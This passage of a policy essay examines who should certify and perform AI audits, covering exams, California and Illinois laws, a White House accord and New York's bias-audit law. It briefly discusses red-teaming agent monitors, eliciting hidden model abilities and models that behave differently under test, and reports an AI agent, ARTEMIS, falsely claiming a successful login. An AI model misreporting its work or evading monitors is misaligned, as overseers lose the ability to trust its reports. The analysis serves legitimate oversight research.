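Modules would still go out of date. Groves and colleagues point to toxicologists, who have to renew their registration every five years. On that schedule, an assessor who qualified in 2023, when most people used AI models to answer questions, could keep the certificate until 2028 without taking an exam on agents. A shorter period would make sense for modules on frontier models, while a module on statistics could last much longer.

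### Two credentials now on sale

ISACA, an international association for IT audit, security and governance professionals, sells the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential. Candidates must already hold ISACA's main auditing certificate or a listed accounting or internal-audit qualification, so a skilled red-teamer with none of these can't get the AAIA. Those who qualify through accounting or internal audit must also work mainly in IT audit or advice.

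The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, according to ISACA's 2025 guide for candidates. It costs $459 for members and $599 for others. AI operations make up 46% of the exam, governance and risk 33%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%. Candidates pass or fail on their total score, so strong answers on governance can make up for weak ones on how to conduct an audit.

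The guide also lists 23 tasks that the certificate is meant to support. About half involve evaluating an organization's policies and programmes, such as those for privacy, incidents and suppliers. One is to evaluate algorithms and models, though the purpose is to ensure that they fit the organization's objectives, policies and procedures. The syllabus includes AI testing techniques, but the exam does not require candidates to use them on a model.

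The IAPP's certificate for AI governance professionals, the AIGP, has an equally simple format. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes a three-hour exam with 100 multiple-choice questions, some of them about case studies. It lists no required qualifications or work experience and recommends at least 30 hours of study. One sample question is about what makes an AI system explainable, and another is about which metrics to track once a model is in use. Holders must earn 20 continuing-education credits a year.

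In *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, IAPP advertises that a holder "can ensure safety and trust" in how people develop and deploy AI. A multiple-choice exam can show that the holder knows what an impact assessment is for and which laws might apply, which is useful for someone who manages AI inside a company, but it can't show that the holder can ensure safety and trust.

Both exams prepare candidates reasonably well for the work that is easiest to standardize, such as checking a management system or reviewing a company's records. Neither tests whether a candidate can elicit a model's hidden abilities, run an uplift study or tell whether a model completed a task or cheated. Employers should treat a passing result as evidence of background knowledge.

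It may be normal for certification to develop late. In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, asked experts how certification had worked in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and cybersecurity. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, after standards and assessment techniques.

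### Examinations on live systems

Some penetration testers take a much harder kind of exam. OffSec, a company that trains and certifies them, gives candidates for its OSCP+ certificate 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack a small network. The network has six machines, each with at least one hidden file that proves the candidate got in. Candidates then have another 24 hours to submit a report, which must be detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack. The pass mark is 70 out of 100, and candidates need no earlier qualification.

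This format avoids much of the trouble examiners would have marking AI assessments. Experts can easily agree on whether a candidate retrieved the file, even though they may disagree about the best way to attack a machine. Candidates can therefore use a method the examiner has never seen.

OffSec has now applied the format to AI. In the exam for its AI Red Teamer certificate (OSAI), candidates spend 24 hours attacking a simulated company network that includes AI systems, according to OffSec's exam guide. The five targets with an AI-focused weakness are worth 75 points in total, and the other three are worth 25 in total. Since the pass mark is 75, even a candidate who gets full marks on the conventional targets needs 50 points from the AI ones. The preparatory course, *AI-300*, starts at $1,749.

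| Credential | Examination | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| AAIA | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | Knowledge of AI governance, operations and auditing |
| AIGP | 100 multiple-choice items in 3 hours | Knowledge of AI governance and law |
| OSCP+ | An attack on six machines in just under 24 hours, plus a report | Skill at breaking into conventional systems without AI chatbots |
| OSAI | An attack on a network with eight scored targets in 24 hours, plus a report | Skill at breaking into systems that include AI, with AI's help |

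The OSAI tests practical skill on AI systems, but only in security. A candidate who passes can probably find a way into a company through a badly protected AI agent. Passing doesn't show that the person can measure whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Someone could build a practical exam for elicitation. Suppose the examiners train a model to answer 70% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, but only 20% unless the user finds the right way to prompt it. A candidate who gets the model to 65% has recovered

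(65 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 90%

of the hidden ability. The examiners know the true figure, so they don't have to agree on the best method. They would need a new model for each sitting, because candidates would soon share the trick. They would also need to check that people who are good at finding planted abilities are good at finding natural ones.

#### Hidden files and real networks

Even a good practical exam is easier to mark than real work, because the examiners planted the weaknesses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which ten professionals attacked a real university network of about 8,000 machines for up to ten hours each. Each found at least one critical vulnerability. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, but most appeared in only one or two people's findings.

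The average professional made 6.9 valid findings, or about 14% of the 49. A client who hired one of the ten would have got a competent tester and still missed most of what the group found. Penetration tests usually last a week or two, so a normal job would find more. Even so, for open-ended work, a certificate can show that a tester is able to find serious flaws, but not that one tester's report is anywhere near complete.

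### When AI supplies the judgement

OffSec bans AI chatbots from the OSCP+ exam, treating them as help from a third party. It strongly encourages OSAI candidates to use AI at every stage of their exam, and warns that those who don't will probably find it extremely difficult. Both rules make sense, but the OSCP+ certifies personal skill, while the OSAI certifies that a person and an AI system can do the job together.

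In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), Lovén, a computing researcher at the University of Oulu in Finland, argues that this problem will affect professional credentials generally. Lovén thinks judgement is no longer scarce, because AI can now rank job applicants, draft a diagnosis or write a compliance report at almost no cost. Economists have often said that AI makes prediction cheap but leaves human judgement scarce, a view Lovén considers out of date. A licence certifies that its holder has scarce judgement, so if AI supplies the judgement, it becomes unclear what the licence is for.

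The law may still require a licensed person to sign. Licence holders could then keep charging high prices for work that has become very cheap. If a state required licensed auditors for AI systems but AI agents did most of the auditing, the auditors' fees might reflect the shortage of licences more than the difficulty of the work.

Lovén's article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how good AI judgement is, but the experiment by Lin and colleagues gives its argument some support. They also tested ARTEMIS, a system that coordinates several AI agents. One version found nine valid vulnerabilities and outscored nine of the ten professionals, at about $59 an hour. A cheaper version outscored half of them at about $18 an hour. A professional costs about $60 an hour. Both versions used models from 2025, and newer ones are much better at this kind of work.

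But Lovén's phrase is "competent-looking judgment", and looking competent isn't enough. Two of the 11 reports from the better version of ARTEMIS were invalid, as were five of the cheaper version's 11, while eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the site had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately. When reports are cheap to produce, the ability to check them becomes more valuable, and an exam could test it by giving candidates a set of AI-written findings and asking which are false.

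#### Someone has to answer for the result

The other reply to Lovén is that somebody must still be answerable when an assessment is wrong. A client can't suspend an AI agent from a profession or make it pay damages. Lovén accepts this and suggests a credential whose holders would be strictly liable for any AI-produced work they sign, so they would be responsible even if they hadn't been careless. Other options are to certify professionals for a particular way of working with AI, as pilots qualify for particular types of aircraft, or to have auditors inspect how a professional uses it.

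Liability would give a signature some value, but only if the signer has time to check the work. An assessor who signs 200 AI-written findings in a 40-hour week has 12 minutes for each. Strict liability would discourage signing this quickly, because the assessor would pay for the mistakes. Liability would work fairly well for a faulty hiring audit but, like insurance, less well for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. In that case, the threat of losing the licence would probably matter more than a lawsuit, and the audit firm would have to carry most of the liability.

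A credential for signing assessments should combine an exam on finding mistakes with duties that make the assessor answerable, including a duty to carry insurance. A register based on conduct could impose those duties without an exam, but it would be unwise to make people answerable for work they can't check.

### Do certified assessors do better work?

The best evidence for any of these credentials would be that certified assessors find more real problems than uncertified ones, or agree with each other more often when judging the same evidence. ISACA's guide mostly lists career benefits, such as higher pay, better chances of being hired and more professional credibility. These show that employers value certificates, but employers may have as much trouble judging assessors as everyone else does.

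Lin and colleagues asked applicants about their certifications, but ten people are far too few to show whether certificates predict performance. To compare two groups, researchers need roughly

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*² / *d*²

people in each. Here *d* is the difference they want to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation between individuals. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The ten professionals' valid findings ranged from 3 to 13, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. Two groups of five could therefore reliably detect only a difference of more than six findings, which is almost as large as the average. Detecting a difference of two would take about 52 people in each group. At the $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid each participant, that would cost about $208,000.

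The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as better work. One professional in the university experiment made 13 valid findings and scored highest for severity, but ranked below another who made eight, because the scoring also rewarded technical complexity. A client worried about intruders might prefer the first professional.

They would also have to compare certified and uncertified people with similar experience. A client can already read a CV, so a certificate is useful only if it predicts something that the CV doesn't. Both groups should be able to use AI agents, as they would at work. If the uncertified group did as well as the certified group, Lovén's argument would look strong, at least for that task.

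Agreement is a good sign when assessors grade the same log, because they should all reach the right answer. It can be a bad sign in an open-ended search. Suppose a network has 49 flaws, and three certified testers each find the same ten because they all learned to look in the same places. Three uncertified testers find only seven each, but search independently. Together the uncertified testers would find about

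49 × (1 − (6/7)³) ≈ 18

flaws, compared with ten for the certified team. A study of credentials for red-teamers should therefore measure what whole teams find, as well as how each member scores.

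## Who gets to do the work

Legislators, developers and the White House have started choosing AI assessors before finding out whether certified assessors do better work. At least five groups want the job or already do part of it. Accountants know how to check a company's controls and sign a report that strangers will rely on. Security assessors test and certify computer systems. Research evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know a lot about how frontier models behave. Public institutes can handle secrets and don't need developers' fees. Developers own the models and still do much of the testing.

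Across Abbott's three arenas, accountants have done best so far in law and evaluators have done best inside the companies, but no group has yet won the public argument.

### What California reserves for registered auditors

AB 1405, a law about AI auditors, covers only audits that assess the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law, according to the final text published by CalMatters. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering.

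This is a mild form of closure, because the state doesn't test auditors before they start. Applicants send the state their business details, any certifications they hold, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The state can remove auditors who break the rules. Its website must say prominently that registration is not an endorsement, which should help buyers who read it.

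California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Checking whether a developer's staff ran the tests promised in its framework is clearly a covered audit, but measuring whether a model could help someone make a pathogen probably isn't, because it tests the model rather than the company's controls.

Red-teaming is harder to classify. When METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's agent monitor, it was testing a control. If Anthropic's framework promised such a monitor, and the company paid for a similar attack in 2029 to show that it was complying, the exercise could well be a covered audit, in which case an unregistered red-teamer who sold it would be breaking the law. The state's Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, can adopt regulations, and it would be useful for one to clarify when red-teaming counts as a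 covered audit.

Registered auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Without that qualification, an auditor facing a new kind of system might have had no lawful way to work. The auditor can instead use a new method, but must still report any material gaps in the evidence or access. However, the auditor decides, at least at first, whether an appropriate standard exists, so a careless one could skip a demanding standard by calling it inappropriate.

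### The accountants' exemption

Licensed accountants must also register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its rules on audit report content and auditor independence. Their reports must still address the required subject matter, and they must follow their own profession's rules, including the code of conduct and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An attestation is an accountant's report on someone else's claim.

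The exemption for accountants covers more than independence. The list of independence rules also requires an audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills among its members, and to comply with any further professional standards the agency adopts. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules count as satisfying the whole list.

Suppose that in 2030 the agency required every audit team to include someone who had passed a practical exam in AI red-teaming. METR would have to comply. An accounting firm could argue that it already complied by following the AICPA's code, which has its own duty of competence. The agency might dispute this, but the wording would support the firm.

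The exemption also covers an accounting firm's employees when they act within the scope of its permit. A machine-learning engineer who left a research evaluator for an accounting firm could therefore do the same audit under different rules. Accountants would mostly answer to their own regulator, because if the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it has to notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

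There is a reasonable case for all this. Accountants have already passed exams and can lose their licences, so a second set of similar rules might add more cost than protection. They are also good at much of what a covered audit involves. Suppose a developer requires a biology test before every model update, and its staff skip the test 5% of the time. If an auditor checks *n* updates at random from a large number, the chance of finding at least one skipped test is

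1 − 0.95^*n*

This is about 72% for 25 updates and 95% for 59. Accountants routinely do this kind of sampling. But a developer that ran a useless biology test before every update would pass, and nothing in the AICPA's code ensures that the auditor would know the test was useless.

### A title for people who assess risk

SB 813 became law alongside AB 1405. It lets the state designate independent verification organizations with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and identifying suitable metrics and methods (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Nonprofits and academic institutions are eligible. Applicants must state which benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use, and the state must consider whether they have enough technical expertise. Research evaluators fit this description much better than most accounting firms do.

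However, the title doesn't guarantee work, because SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a verification organization. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but doesn't settle the case. The title is therefore more like "chartered surveyor" than a dentist's licence.

The legislature also moved the definition of an audit towards accountants' usual work. An earlier version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version has the same definition as AB 1405, so an auditor can do a covered audit by examining the company's controls without testing the system.

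This change left it unclear whether an organization that only tests models can be a verification organization. SB 813 requires a verification organization to be an AI auditor. It defines an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which are now audits of controls. But under another clause, a verification organization can register without auditing compliance with state law.

The agency has until January 2028 to settle the criteria. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so evaluators and developers should both have a say. It must also align the criteria with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable, and let companies reuse reports they commissioned for similar purposes. These two requirements could save companies a lot of duplicated work. But because accountants have had far longer to write standards,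 the requirements could also bring accountants' methods into the part of the law that seems to suit evaluators best.

### A guaranteed client in Illinois

Illinois requires frontier developers to buy independent audits, which California's laws do not. Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on the Illinois law, SB 315, summarizes it in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must have an audit every year, and the law sets rules on access, record-keeping and publishing the results. They must also publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance.

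Few organizations could assess all of that well. Accountants know about governance, and security assessors know about cybersecurity, but judging a developer's work on catastrophic risk takes someone who understands frontier models. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column on a news site for accountants, says the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". In Abbott's theory, contests between occupations often start with work that no existing profession covers.

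Virginia is further behind. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing independent verification organizations, and Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The commission can propose that an existing state agency or a new one handle the licensing. That choice could matter as much as the licensing exam, because an agency that already regulates one of the competing occupations may be inclined to trust people in that occupation.

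### An accord that leaves the job open

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

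1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three and receives their reports.

Large listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. This helps accountants, because a board that sees AI safety as another control problem will probably turn to the kind of firm it already uses for such problems. But the controls are supposed to catch models that hack other people's systems or help with weapons, and an ordinary accounting firm has little experience of either. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets companies hire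 from either occupation.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding" when it reported the first deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The companies agreed those deadlines with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

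The order is odd, since a company could hire its auditor a month before it has decided what its controls must achieve. The auditor might be tempted to help write the standards and then audit the company against them. A company could also meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. With only four weeks, most companies will probably choose someone they already work with.

Developers may also get to write the rules for their auditors. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such an organization for American stockbrokers. If the AI organization could decide who qualifies as an auditor, developers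 would collectively choose their own auditors. That would be quite different from the independent oversight body that Brundage and colleagues want.

### Competing claims since September

The accord does not say what qualifications assessors need, and people across the market have argued about this. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) warned that two developers could both keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of their work. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report.

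These are sensible demands, and Schellman would find them easier to meet than a small research group would. Desai also mentions that assurance professionals have spent decades developing standards for finance, cybersecurity and privacy. In Abbott's terms, she is claiming a new task by using abstract knowledge about independence and evidence that her occupation developed for older tasks. But she writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, that assurance professionals understand controls, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

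In October, the AICPA made a more concrete bid by joining with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). AIUC sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, and has its own standard for them, AIUC-1.

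The joint product pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination. Licensed, independent accountants use the SOC 2 criteria to assess controls over an organization's information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). According to Desai, AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agents themselves, repeated every quarter. Journal of Accountancy reports that the product is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

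Quarterly testing is a real advantage. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, the length of task that the best models can complete will grow by a factor of

2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

between quarterly tests, and by a factor of about 10 between annual audits like those in Illinois. But the joint product is about business risk, such as a customer-service agent that leaks private data. A bank deciding whether to buy that agent may find the certificate useful. It would tell a government very little about whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

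The product also shows how accountants and technical specialists might work together. AIUC developed AIUC-1 with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organization MITRE, according to Schellman, the standard's first accredited auditor. An accounting firm can therefore do the auditing, but people from outside accounting had a large part in writing the criteria. Schellman describes itself as one of the top 50 accounting firms in the United States and also sells security assessments, so the contest between accountants and security assessors is mostly over for firms like this.

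Accountants were interested well before the accord. AICPA (2025) wrote to the White House to explain what it considered appropriate third-party assurance for AI. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, an executive at EY, one of the largest accounting firms, describes a growing range of services that cover AI systems from development to retirement. Another contributor says that most people who present AI assessments to customers "take a page out of the SOC playbook". If that is right, accountants have already influenced what AI audit reports look like, including those written by non-accountants.

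Even supporters of independent verification rely on accountants' reputation. Transparency Coalition says AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms, but that the work is "technical and legal" rather than financial. This is a reason to give at least some of it to people who aren't accountants.

### Inside the companies

The two leading American developers chose research evaluators when they gave outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

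OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specializes in studying the inner workings of models. Each has an agreed scope. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

None of the four is an accounting firm, and someone who hadn't built similar tests would find it hard to do a job like Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Abbott warned that formal agreements can mean little in daily work, and METR's current access to Anthropic probably gives it more influence over frontier safety than any registered auditor will have in 2029.

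Evaluators are still in a weaker position than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank examiner works for a government that can penalize the bank, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation and can criticize a release but not stop it. Anthropic can also redact METR's assessments, as it could with the one in November. Abbott's term for this kind of position is advisory control, although a developer that ignored published criticism could lose some customers' trust.

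Embedded work may also conflict with the new law, AB 1405, which forbids registered auditors to evaluate a system or control that they materially designed or developed. Suppose a METR employee embedded at Anthropic finds a hole in the agent monitor and suggests a fix, which Anthropic's engineers then build. If the suggestion counts as material design, METR couldn't later do a covered audit of that part of the monitor. The most useful embedded evaluators could gradually disqualify themselves from signing the official audit.

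One solution is to have one organization help improve the controls and another audit them. That would be easy for accountants, who have long dealt with this sort of conflict, but harder for evaluators, because there are so few of them. AB 1405 also bars auditors from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People often move between developers and evaluators, so this could rule out some of the best candidates.

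### Why governments might do the most sensitive tests

Some tests are too dangerous to share widely. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon requires knowing which of its answers are correct. American law keeps much of that knowledge secret, so an evaluator without security clearance couldn't mark the test. In biology, a good test might list the steps where novices usually get stuck, and anyone who stole it could use the list as a guide.

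The risk of a leak grows with the number of organizations that hold the material. If each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, and the risks are independent, then the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one holder. With ten it is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

This favours giving such tests to one or two public institutes instead of requiring every registered auditor to run them. Institutes can also get help from people who know what real attackers do, as the UK AI Security Institute did when the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of its hardest simulated network. Because taxpayers fund them, they don't risk losing their next contract by writing a critical report.

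The arguments against public testers are political. Unless a law guarantees access, they depend on developers' goodwill much as private testers do. Governments can also change their testers' priorities quickly. The American institute got a new name and a new emphasis in 2025, and its British counterpart moved to a different department in July 2026. A government might also want to use a dangerous ability itself. If its institute found that a model was unusually good at breaking into foreign networks, some officials might prefer to leave that ability in place.

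Secrecy makes all of these problems harder for outsiders to notice. An institute could reduce them by publishing which dangers it tested for, how much effort it put into testing and a short conclusion, while keeping the test materials secret. A private auditor could then do a control audit, checking whether the developer had acted on the conclusion. An accountant could do this without seeing the test materials.

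### The settlement that seems to be forming

The obvious prediction is that accountants and security assessors will audit companies' controls, research evaluators will test the models, and public institutes will run the tests that are too sensitive for anyone else. California's laws fit this division fairly well, with a register for people who audit controls and a separate title for people who assess risk. The AICPA's joint offering fits it about as well, pairing an accountant's examination with a separate certification that involves technical tests.

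But controls and tests are hard to separate in practice. An accountant can confirm that an agent monitor exists, that it was switched on all year and that staff answered its alerts within an hour. These checks don't show whether an agent could get past the monitor. The accord asks the external auditor to assess whether the controls are working, and for many AI controls the only good way to find out is to attack them.

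That makes subordination a serious alternative. An accounting firm could sign the audit and hire red-teamers to do the attacks, much as doctors traditionally directed nurses. AB 1405 makes this easier by extending the accountants' exemption to their employees. Evaluators would still do the technical work, but the accounting firm would choose the scope and decide which findings were serious enough to report. AIUC-1 is a partial counterexample because an accounting firm audits against criteria that AIUC and its partners developed.

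Evaluators also do some of the work predicted to go to accountants. METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of sabotage, much as an auditor reviews a company's accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI could both name METR as their external auditor under the accord without hiring an accounting firm.

For ordinary business AI, a division of labour seems to be forming, with accountants in a strong position. There are many clients, they already buy SOC 2 reports, and the risks are mostly familiar. For frontier models, the developers are still in charge. They choose which outsiders to use, agree the scope and can redact the results, while evaluators advise them. Illinois could change this if its annual audits lead to public findings that a developer can't easily ignore. The evidence for both conclusions comes from new laws, pilots and contracts, many less than three months old.

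### Decisions that will test this

Several decisions over the next two years should show who is winning. One is the AICPA's revision of the SOC 2 criteria, which is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

| Date | Decision | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The six companies hire external auditors | Whether they choose accountants, evaluators or both, and whether the auditors may attack the controls |
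| After 15 January 2027 | The AICPA settles the new SOC 2 criteria | Whether accountants will have to consider how AI systems behave, or only how companies manage them |
| Early 2027 | Virginia's legislators may consider a licensing bill | Which agency would issue the licences, and whether applicants would have to show technical skill |
| By 1 January 2028 | California sets its criteria for verification organizations | Whether an organization that only tests models can qualify |
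| 1 January 2029 | California's ban on unregistered auditors starts | Whether red-teamers have to register, and whether any new competence rules apply to accountants |
| No date yet | The White House may allow a self-regulatory organization | Whether developers get to decide who is a qualified auditor |

The December contracts will provide the earliest evidence, but the auditors' names could be misleading. A developer might hire a famous accounting firm to satisfy the accord and still rely on embedded evaluators to learn what its models can do. Better evidence would be who can query an unreleased model, who can publish without permission, and whether the board's new committee hears from them directly.

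## What happened when other fields codified early

Lawmakers and companies are setting rules for AI auditors before anyone has measured how well the auditors' methods work. Other fields have done much the same. New York City has required one kind of AI audit since 2023, American engineers spent two decades on a licence for software developers, and the US Defense Department began grading the security of computers in 1983. Steam boilers and forensic evidence are less closely related to AI, but they show how much depends on whether people notice when a method fails. These cases can help explain how early codification does harm, and whether bad timing was the cause, but five well-known examples can't establish how often that harm occurs.

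### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that a tool must have had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

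An independent auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Take a tool that selects 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so the impact ratio for women is

0.22 / 0.30 ≈ 0.73

Since 1978, American regulators have treated a selection ratio below 0.8 (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group) as a possible sign of discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.73 and keep using its hiring tool, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

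The city therefore codified one of the most familiar measures in employment law rather than an untested new method, but that measure leaves out a lot. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because the audit covers only one type of bias and only race and gender. For example, a tool could reject everyone over 50 and still have a perfect ratio for women.

Pooling can hide a problem even within the categories the law covers. The city lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Imagine that one small employer's tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. The tool's other customers select 570 of 1,900 men and 570 of 1,900 women. The combined ratio is

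(590 / 2,000) / (610 / 2,000) ≈ 0.97

The small employer could publish a nearly perfect result for a tool that selects men twice as often as women in its own office.

Auditors may examine more than the ratio, but they don't have to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law thus codified the easy calculation but not these harder decisions. The calculation is now easy enough to automate, a change similar to the one Abbott described in cataloguing. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their auditing firm built to do this, and list problems they met with the required data, the groups covered and the impact ratios themselves.

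#### Very few audits to read

Wright and colleagues had student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a separate count of 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's law applies if an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight can argue that it is exempt. Wright and colleagues call the result "null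 compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

This also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may have shown little bias, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't cover them. Some employers stopped using the tools even without enforcement, as Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports. If the tools were biased, that would protect applicants, unless the employers went back to relying on managers, whose selections nobody audits.

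For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had not established an effective auditing regime. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of which tools it covered, auditors struggled to get data, and people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers had to settle these questions among themselves, without input from job applicants.

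#### A regulator that waited for complaints

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

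DCWP had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and had found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditor's independence or the data. Neither check covered the much larger number of employers that had published nothing.

DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violators without them. Because DCWP relies on complaints and its hotline loses most of them, it would have little evidence of non-compliance even if the problem were widespread.

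#### The metric or the enforcement?

If DCWP had checked every employer in the city, the public would have seen many more impact ratios, but discrimination by age or disability could have continued unnoticed because the metric was too narrow. If the law had instead required an excellent audit and DCWP had enforced it just as weakly, hardly anyone would have read one. Waiting for better science before passing the law would not have fixed enforcement problems such as the hotline.

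So far, weak enforcement and the loose definition of a covered tool have probably done more damage than the ratio, because most employers never published one. Enforcement could become stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the DCWP has a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a new analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If published audits multiply over the next two years and employers still don't fix or replace biased tools, the metric will be much more to blame.

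Scope is less of a problem for frontier AI, since a state can name the few developers it wants to cover. The lesson about the metric still applies in full. Illinois's auditors will be free to do more than the law requires, as New York's are, but their clients will be paying for the extra work and may dislike the results.

### Licensing software engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. Supporters argued for licensing on safety grounds. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, argues that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in medical devices, factories and aircraft, so the reasons for licensing other engineers now applied to software too. It would be strange to require a licence to design a machine's steel frame but not to write the code that controls its radiation dose. Supporters also thought licensing would help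 the field mature, as Sharma now argues for AI.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, disagreed. In May 1999 its council called licensing premature and said it wouldn't solve the problems of software quality. A year later the ACM left a joint committee on the profession because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. The council feared that the public would take a licence as a guarantee of reliable software, when nobody knew enough to guarantee that.

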